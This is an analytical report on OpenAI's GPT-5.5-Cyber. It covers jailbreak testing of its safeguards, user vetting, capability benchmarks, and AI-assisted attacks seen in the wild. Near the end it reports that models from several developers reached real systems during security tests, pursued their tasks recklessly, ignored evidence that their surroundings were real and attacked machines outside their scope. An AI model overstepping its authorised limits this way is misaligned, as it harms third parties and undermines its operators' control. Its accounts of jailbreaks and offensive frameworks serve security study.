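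The fall from 0.964 to 0.928 means that the share of answers outside the policy doubled, from 3.6% to 7.2%. OpenAI chose the prompts because they were hard and warned against reading the scores as error rates in everyday use. It did not explain the fall or break the errors down by type. The result is worrying if GPT-5.5 mostly helped people it should have refused, but if it mostly refused legitimate work, the main harm was to defenders. The scores also appear to be for the model without the conversation monitor, which might have caught some of the bad answers.

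Outside specialists hired by OpenAI then tried to break the safeguards as a whole. They used prompts chosen to test the boundary of the policy on severe misuse, including long tasks that the model works through in many steps on its own. OpenAI adjusted its settings during this testing, and reported that the final launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak the specialists' campaigns had found and verified. Blocking known jailbreaks is necessary, but future attackers will probably try others. OpenAI did not say how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or how many jailbreaks they found.

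UK AISI also tested the safeguards. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A configuration problem later kept UK AISI from verifying OpenAI's final fix. OpenAI said it had blocked all the verified jailbreaks, but that statement covered only those from OpenAI's own outside campaigns, so it does not show whether the fix worked against UK AISI's method.

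Six hours is a small obstacle for a skilled criminal group, though it would stop many casual users. An attacker using an ordinary account might also trigger a review and lose the account. OpenAI does not say in its summary whether UK AISI faced that risk during its test, and the card has no figures on how quickly account enforcement catches someone trying jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and promised to continue the search after release.

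These tests all concern GPT-5.5 or the later general model. Neither the May nor the June post on GPT-5.5-Cyber mentions a system card for it or any results from attempts to break its safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November with its own system card, according to the launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

### Vetting people instead of refusing requests

OpenAI argues for vetting users because a defender's request is hard to tell from an attacker's. Checking who is asking gives the company evidence that the request itself does not contain.

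Refusing everyone also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that AI agents could undermine conventional defence, which assumes that attackers will find it impractical to get through several layers of protection at every target. Defenders have long attacked their own systems to prepare for real attacks, and the paper criticises AI developers for avoiding offensive skills altogether instead of using them in the same way.

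UK AISI's jailbreak supports part of this argument. A skilled attacker could get past the safeguards the institute tested, while an honest defender would probably accept the refusal and stop, so to that extent refusals burden the wrong people. Refusals are still useful in a public model because without them anyone could get the same help without skill or effort. OpenAI kept them for the general public and relaxed them only for people it had vetted.

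OpenAI's completion test shows that GPT-5.5-Cyber gave vetted users many more answers than GPT-5.6 Sol would. As OpenAI describes it, the test counts responses and does not measure whether the recipients were defenders or whether their systems became safer.

Because permissions belong to accounts, an attacker who takes over an approved user's account needs no jailbreak. Phishing-resistant login protects against one of the most common ways of taking over an account, but the rule requiring it for individuals took effect 25 days after the preview opened. It also offers little protection if malware on a defender's computer can use an open session, or if the attacker works for the approved organisation. CAISI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent found a way for an attacker to pose as a user on other websites, so outside testers can look for this general kind of weakness. OpenAI has not published a similar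 test of Trusted Access accounts.

OpenAI may also approve the wrong person. An identity check can confirm an applicant's identity and employer, but it is much weaker evidence of their intentions. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals. If it misjudged one in a thousand, a few attackers would get looser filters. Fewer people had GPT-5.5-Cyber, and they went through stronger checks, so a mistake was less likely but would matter more. OpenAI has not published how many applicants it turned away or how many approved accounts it later shut down, and none of its published tests estimates the error rate.

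A vetted, honest user can still cause harm if the model goes beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of its user or developer. OpenAI advised customers to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model may touch, and have an automated reviewer check risky actions before they happen. Identity checks don't stop a model from exceeding a user's request, and the published safeguard tests for GPT-5.5 were about users trying to get forbidden help.

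OpenAI replied to these objections that the benefit justified the risk. It argued that attackers would soon use AI at a speed and scale that defenders could not match without it, and that defenders had less and less time to prepare. It said it limited the risk through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. These controls are reasonable, and several would make an attacker's work harder, but OpenAI only described its policy and gave no evidence of how often the controls fail.

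Vetting can also shut out people who need the help. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricted access gives big companies a useful head start. But he argues that these companies depend on open-source software whose independent maintainers are left exposed to automated discovery tools. He was criticizing GPT-6 Cyber, but the same problem existed in June. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

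For those projects, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded a scheme called Patch the Planet, which more than 30 projects had agreed to join by 22 June. The scheme paid security researchers to use OpenAI's advanced models on a project's code and to check each finding before passing it on, so that maintainers would not have to sort through thousands of unreliable reports. Maintainers received ChatGPT subscriptions, credits and conditional access to OpenAI's code-scanning tool, Codex Security, but GPT-5.5-Cyber was not among the listed benefits.

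## What the capability tests found

The damage a wrongly approved user could do depends partly on how well the model can hack. No government results for GPT-5.5-Cyber have been published, so the closest evidence is CAISI's pre-launch test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI summarised that test in the GPT-5.5 system card, along with tests by its own staff, UK AISI and the security company Irregular.

### CAISI's test of GPT-5.5

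CAISI tested both the launch checkpoint and the one with reduced refusals. The second let CAISI measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise have hidden, without first finding a jailbreak.

Refusals distort scores most on long tasks. Suppose a model has all the skill an attack needs but refuses 2% of the steps at random. It would complete 98% of one-step puzzles but only about 52% of 32-step attacks, because it must get through all 32 steps without refusing (0.98^32 ≈ 0.52). The second score alone would make the model look much less capable than it is.

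CAISI used capture-the-flag challenges, a vulnerability discovery benchmark and probing by specialists. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string, so testers can run hundreds of challenges and compare models on equal terms. But the solver knows from the start that a flaw exists and that someone has already found it. A discovery benchmark is closer to a researcher's work, because the model has to find the flaw's location in a program. Scorers usually check answers against known flaws, so a model may get no credit for finding a new one. OpenAI does not name the benchmark CAISI used.

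In probing, specialists choose the tasks rather than work through fixed questions, follow up promising answers and judge how useful the model's help is. They can examine skills such as choosing a target, which has no single right answer for a program to check, but their work is hard for other testers to repeat. CAISI's specialists switched checkpoints at each refusal. This shows roughly what a determined attacker could get after bypassing the refusals, but it combines the two checkpoints into one result, and OpenAI does not report how often the specialists had to switch.

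According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on the capture-the-flag challenges and the discovery benchmark. The specialists saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex on work that included finding flaws, exploiting them and selecting targets. The card does not give CAISI's scores, the number of tasks or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how large the benchmark gain was or what the specialists would have called more than marginal.

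A model can improve a lot on benchmarks while experts see little improvement. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's better results on OpenAI's simulated networks to persistence, which helps most when a task has a definite end. Choosing a target or deciding which bug deserves a week's work takes judgement, and GPT-5.5 was weakest at this in OpenAI's research test on real software, described below. This may explain CAISI's two findings, although the summary is too short to confirm it.

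On 1 May, four days before Lehane's post, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that included GPT-5.5 for comparison. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, adds a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview. On the same challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, each with a standard error of nearly three points, so the test does not clearly separate them. Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench, scoring 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. This benchmark tests how well a model can build exploits for a real, heavily defended program: V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. The model gets 41 recent flaws in V8, along with the patch for each,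 and its score depends on how much control its exploits gain, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

For these tests, CAISI disabled the filters around the American models but not the refusals trained into them, so GPT-5.5 could still have lost points by refusing. CAISI has not said whether it used the same challenges before the launch. Neither comparison includes GPT-5.3-Codex, so these scores cannot show what "marginal" meant.

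### UK AISI's expert puzzles

UK AISI also received a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals. It gave GPT-5.5 a suite of "narrow tasks", each of which tests a particular skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes expert tasks as suited to people with more than ten years' experience in security.

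GPT-5.5 solved all the easier tasks. It scored 66.7% on the expert tasks at pass@1 (the average success rate on a single attempt) and 90.5% at pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts). GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% and 71.4%, respectively. The pass@5 result was the highest UK AISI had recorded, but the institute noted that GPT-5.5's lead over the other models was within the margin of error.

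Judging by the gap between its two scores, GPT-5.5 probably fails some tasks however often it tries. If every attempt had an independent 66.7% chance of success, all five attempts would fail only once in 243 times (one third to the fifth power). Pass@5 would then be 99.6%, but UK AISI measured 90.5%.

The card does not give the number of expert tasks, but the percentages and margins fit a set of 21, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19. If all 21 had been equally hard, two or more would have remained unsolved after five attempts in only about one in 300 such tests. More likely, two tasks were close to impossible for the model, and it succeeded in about 74% of its attempts at the other 19. Repeated attempts would then help an attacker a lot with those 19 tasks but hardly at all with the other two.

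There were so few tasks that each is worth nearly five percentage points, so GPT-5.5 solved four more expert tasks than GPT-5.4. UK AISI's margins of error on the pass@5 scores, 13 to 20 points, overlap. The improvement is probably real, since it appears at both pass@1 and pass@5, but its size is uncertain.

UK AISI limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Scores were still rising near that limit, so GPT-5.5 might score above 90.5% with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

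### The 32-step attack and its missing defenders

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that capture-the-flag challenges are too simple and unrealistic to assess advanced models, and that they represent defensive monitoring poorly. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. Its network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model has to exploit unpatched software, badly configured systems and reused passwords.

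GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had ever completed it. One success proves that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to about 45%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts. The institute did not explain why this differed from the card's result, but chance alone could account for it. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete the range at most once in 38% of ten-attempt tests and at least three times in 32%. The table below gives the same calculation for other models.

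| Model and date of report | Attempts completed | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap even between a model with six successes and one with a single success. The average number of steps completed separates models better, because every attempt contributes to it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched GPT-5.5's April result, and its weights were due for public release within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3's average at 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

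The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was built in deliberately. On a monitored network, every step risks discovery. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the intruder out, only 19% of otherwise perfect attacks would reach the goal. A failed attempt would also warn the defenders before the next one. Failures have no consequences in the laboratory, so "at least once in ten" looks more useful to an attacker than it would be against an alert target.

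The result is still relevant even though the range has no defenders, because many small organisations have nobody watching their networks either. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks on its own if they had weak security and it already had access. The range does not test whether the model can gain that access. It also leaves out advantages that real attackers have, such as human guidance and better tools built around the model.

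GPT-5.5 failed UK AISI's other range, which simulates an industrial control system like those that run power stations and factories. By May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. UK AISI warned in its study of open-weight models that a stalled attack isn't enough to tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. GPT-5.5's failure therefore does not show that it knew too little about industrial systems.

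### Irregular's tests and OpenAI's fifteen scenarios

Irregular tested individual skills and long attacks separately. On short challenges, GPT-5.5 averaged 98% at simulated network attacks, 92% at finding and exploiting flaws and 54% at evading detection. It solved every short challenge at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had not solved.

On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved seven at least once and GPT-5.4 solved five. The average success rate across all 11 rose from 9% to 26%. Counting only the scenarios each model solved at least once, the rate works out to about 41% for GPT-5.5 and 20% for GPT-5.4. The average cost of a success fell by a factor of 2.7.

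Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 would substantially help novice and moderately skilled operators find and exploit flaws, and could sometimes help highly skilled ones. It saw limits to how far this help would extend to real attacks, partly because the model was weak at operational security (keeping an attack hidden and hard to trace). The model's 54% on evasion is consistent with that conclusion. This weakness also matters when interpreting the results from the undefended ranges, which leave out evasion, the part of an attack at which GPT-5.5 did worst.

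OpenAI ran its own 15 simulated network scenarios. It gave the model 16 trials at each and counted a scenario as passed if a single trial succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 (93%), GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11.

This rule is a good test of whether a model can ever do something, but a poor measure of how often it succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 trials. With a 30% chance per trial, it would pass almost as reliably as a model that never failed. A model with a true success rate of 17% would still fail all 16 trials about one time in 20, so a fail doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

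A single scenario can therefore change from pass to fail by chance. GPT-5.3-Codex passed Firewall Evasion, in which the model uses stolen credentials to change a network's rules. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it. The increase from 11 to 14 scenarios passed probably reflects real progress, but OpenAI did not publish the number of successful trials behind each pass, which would have shown how much.

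One of GPT-5.5's new passes was in a scenario with some defence, which neither earlier model had passed. The model had to discover the network's detection rules and work around them, and the system locked it out if it set off too many alarms at once. This was the closest scenario in the card to a defended network, but the lockout was temporary and one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass. All three models failed a scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic to steal a key.

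OpenAI's two other tests were less informative. GPT-5.5 scored so highly on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that they could no longer be used to compare strong models. On CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier models. CVE-Bench scores single attempts, so it measures consistency, which the 15 scenarios do not.

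### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and not Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous hacking ability, and the GPT-5.6 system card quotes both definitions in full. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

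A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It could develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Critical is far above High because of its demands for many systems, new strategies and complete independence.

Simulated networks with planted weaknesses can hardly show that a model is Critical. OpenAI's main evidence was a test called VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.5 searched for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. The model had the source code and a system that let it pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. For a finding to count for more, the model had to produce an input that reproduced the problem, and OpenAI's checking system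 had to confirm that the problem gave an attacker some real power.

GPT-5.5 sustained research for days, wrote working test inputs and explained the causes of crashes. In its best runs, it found plausible memory flaws in hardened programs, and in some cases it gained a controlled ability to read data, change it or redirect the program's execution. These abilities are parts of an exploit, but GPT-5.5 did not combine them into a complete, working exploit on its own, or reach any other result that OpenAI's checks confirmed as Critical.

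OpenAI found that the model searched widely enough but struggled to decide which leads deserved more work, to turn crashes into something an attacker could control, and to discard bugs that could do no more than crash a program. OpenAI took this as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one. People supervised and redirected some of the research during these runs, so even the partial successes were not fully independent.

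The rating is reasonable on this evidence, but the case against Critical rests on what the tests failed to find. OpenAI does not give the number of programs it tested or the computing budget. A larger budget, better tools around the model or a luckier run might have produced an exploit. OpenAI also limited its conclusion to software in its standard configuration, but many customers change the default settings, sometimes making the software less safe.

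OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its next general-purpose model, the same rating after a similar test. The model solved 19 of the 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's test suites. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and able to find and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems. Those abilities resemble the Critical definition, except that the definition requires many hardened critical systems. It doesn't specify a number, so OpenAI's rating depends heavily on how "many" is interpreted.

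### How far the results carry over to GPT-5.5-Cyber

GPT-5.5's results should carry over well to the first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive. The tests with the reduced-refusal checkpoint are the best guide to the preview's abilities.

The test results may overstate what an approved user could get from the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five advanced requests in OpenAI's August test, while CAISI's specialists could turn to a second checkpoint. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the same requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. These figures measure how often the models complied, not whether the exploits they wrote worked. But they suggest that refusals sometimes kept defenders from using the May preview's full capabilities.

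However, teaching a model to comply with security requests might also improve its technique, because the training probably includes examples of good security work. OpenAI reported that its next cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than the base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding new flaws in current open-source software and judging their severity. It attributed the difference to specialised training.

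The GPT-5.5 results are better read as a minimum for the more capable June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. That version's largest reported gain was in turning known flaws into working exploits, which is close to where GPT-5.5 got stuck in VulnLMP. OpenAI published three benchmark results in June, but none were from VulnLMP, so there is less evidence for a rating below Critical for this version than for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed to produce a critical-severity exploit, which makes it less likely that the June version could have produced one, but they are different models.

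Most of these tests also ran the model with little or no human help, whereas OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to professionals who would direct it. An experienced researcher can supply the judgement that GPT-5.5 lacked by dropping a hopeless lead after an hour and keeping the model on a good one. Together they might find and exploit flaws that neither could alone. CAISI's probing, in which specialists worked with the model, came closest to measuring this combined ability. The specialists' verdict of a marginal increase is therefore more relevant to GPT-5.5-Cyber than its brevity suggests, at least for the May version.

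### Hacking ability after May 2026

UK AISI tracks progress by the length of tasks models can complete. It estimates how long each narrow task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or increasing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is about a 5.9-fold increase a year.

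GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both well above even the faster trend. UK AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a steeper trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without the limit. Experts had been timed on little more than a third of all the tasks and the other durations are estimates, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than the doubling time.

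Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, were also catching up. In July UK AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate did not show how soon open models would match the jump made by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it wrote no exploits that could run arbitrary code, while the most capable models wrote them for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

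In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp increase in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 54% for GPT-5.5 in April. If the challenges stayed comparable, OpenAI's models made almost no progress at hiding from defenders while they improved at nearly everything else. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

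UK AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy, to test how models would do without a planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the range as a company network whose designers had considered likely threats and had the design reviewed for security. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

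| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74% at the same 95% confidence level, so this result is much more certain than GPT-5.5's one success in ten attempts. According to UK AISI, the GPT-6 models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

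Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a setup error gave the model a head start. UK AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what someone with the public version could do. The head start made the network easier than its designers intended, but if all three models ran on the same setup, it does not explain why the GPT-6 models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

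GPT-5.5 did not take the test, but it would very probably have failed too, as would the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, since Irregular rated GPT-5.6 Sol slightly above GPT-5.5. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 models Critical, and UK AISI said its results supported that. Irregular's finding on fully hardened targets does not necessarily conflict with this, because the two organisations attacked different targets. UK AISI's network followed many good security practices but had nobody guarding it, and the Critical definition does not specify whether a hardened target must have people actively defending it.

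## What attackers and defenders did with AI in practice

Attackers had been using AI against real networks for months by the time UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. The attacks investigators described in the autumn mostly used old weaknesses, free software and cheap models. In April, officials in Washington had worried about models that could find new flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

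### People attacking with AI

The evidence from before the summer comes largely from AI developers' own records. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat-intelligence staff. The company concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, but that "orchestration" did. This seems to mean how well users organised the model's work.

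These cases certainly involved AI, because every account was using Anthropic's models. It is less certain that they involved harm, since a user can violate the rules without hacking into anything. The sample leaves out people Anthropic failed to catch and people who used other models, so it cannot show how common AI-assisted hacking was or whether it was growing.

By autumn the main concern was software known as agentic offensive frameworks. The operator sets a goal, and the framework uses an AI model to split it into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to do next, often against many targets at once. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source security testing program released in July. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

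ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. Web crawls between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers also run ARTEX, so the count measures how far the tool spread, not how many attackers used it.

#### The British report of 24 November

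In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It based this on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. The effects ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

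The NCSC attributed the change to frameworks combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. It said that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses were new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the frameworks make a lot of noise on a network and are therefore easy to detect. This fits the laboratory results, in which OpenAI's models improved at nearly everything except evading detection. The agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

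Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a figure for the rise. Reports to an agency can also increase because victims have learned what to look for, and NCSC officials had sounded less sure a few weeks earlier. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), on 3 November they were pointing to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen without more exploitation of the newly found flaws, for example if attackers used ARTEX against old, unpatched servers.

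#### The American warnings

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, and does not mean that the attackers had anything beyond ordinary models. The bureau drew on reports it had received and on its own investigations. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that it did not name the agencies or the culprits, or announce any arrests. The bureau also did not say how many incidents there were.

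The FBI explained how to recognise these attacks. Some attackers leave the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. Others create account names within seconds, rewrite failed requests almost at once, or use newly found passwords immediately. The label is good evidence that the tool was used, although the FBI warned that attackers may change it. Speed is weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts are also fast.

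The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks. The victims included federal agencies and state and local governments. CISA gave no count and did not distinguish failed attempts from break-ins. The Hacker News notes that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

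Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack that spread through the software company ConnectWise to its customers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. That is a success rate below 5%, but attempts take so few resources that an attacker can tolerate failing at most targets.

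The broadest figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% and blamed AI. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) opens by saying that breaches had doubled, which is the top of that range. At one of the firms, Israel-based Sygnia, Guy Segal realised that the company had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Sixteen firms are a small sample, and they sell protection against the threat they were describing. Their workload is good evidence that breaches increased, but much weaker evidence of how many were due to AI.

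#### Which models the attackers used

CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI. Eric Loui, an analyst there, said that even easily available open models such as China's DeepSeek could become powerful hacking tools with a good framework around them. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he told a conference in November, as Johnson reports. One attacker gave a model the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website's input.

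None of these reports documents misuse of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is only mildly reassuring because most of them do not identify the model behind an attack. Resale of commercial access is the practice most relevant to OpenAI's vetting, because an approved customer who sold access could give strangers the permissive answers that OpenAI reserved for defenders. In its remarks, the NCSC did not indicate whose models the resellers were offering.

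### Models that broke into real systems

Some of the year's intrusions involved no malicious user. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August that the GPT-5.6 models had become available for government work. Weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models, apparently from the same family, had been involved in carrying out an autonomous attack. The attack was public by the time the government began using the newer models, and it may be the OpenAI incident that Martin mentions.

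Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Google said in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test, and Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems.

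Tests for misuse can miss this kind of failure because they are designed around harm caused by a malicious user. The published safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 checked whether such a user could get forbidden help, and CAISI's capability tests measured how well the model could hack. In the summer incidents, the testers had legitimate reasons to ask for hacking and the models were right to attempt it, but the models attacked the wrong machines.

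A capture-the-flag challenge cannot easily reveal whether a model respects boundaries. In a properly sealed environment, the model is allowed to attack every machine it can reach, so one that ignores boundaries scores as well as a careful one, and perhaps better. A checkpoint that refuses less may also lack some of the caution that would make the finished model stop.

To test for overreach, evaluators would have to put something off limits. They could leave a password to an unrelated system where the model was likely to find it and record whether the model used it. They could also add clues halfway through the exercise that the practice target belonged to a real company. The useful score would be how often the model stopped or asked for instructions. OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 mentions no test of this kind.

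Capability tests help estimate how much damage a model could do if it strayed. But a model needs little skill to use an exposed password, so a rating below Critical gives only limited assurance against this risk.

The problem is especially relevant to GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI offered it for authorised attacks. A penetration tester's model is supposed to break into systems, and whether that is lawful depends on which ones the client has agreed to include. OpenAI's advice to isolate such work is sensible because isolation does not rely on the model's judgement, but in Anthropic's incidents the isolation had failed.

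### What defenders found and what they fixed

The only public claim about what GPT-5.5-Cyber's first users achieved is one sentence in OpenAI's launch post, which mentions mock attacks on critical systems and confirmed high-severity flaws. OpenAI did not say how many flaws were confirmed or whether anyone had fixed them. It published more about Daybreak and its open-source scheme, Patch the Planet.

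The table shows OpenAI's figures, which *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (Riley, 2026) and *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June.

| Work | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, first five days | Hundreds of issues | Dozens of patches merged |
| Codex Security, since March | No total reported | More than 500,000 findings logged as fixed |
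| Chrome's V8 engine | Five exploitable bugs | Not reported |
| WebKit, used in Safari | More than ten flaws | Not reported |
| Firefox | One flaw in WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in browsers | Patched |
| dnsmasq, a networking program | Patterns matching four of six later-catalogued flaws | All six fixed |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old flaw in the kernel | Not reported |

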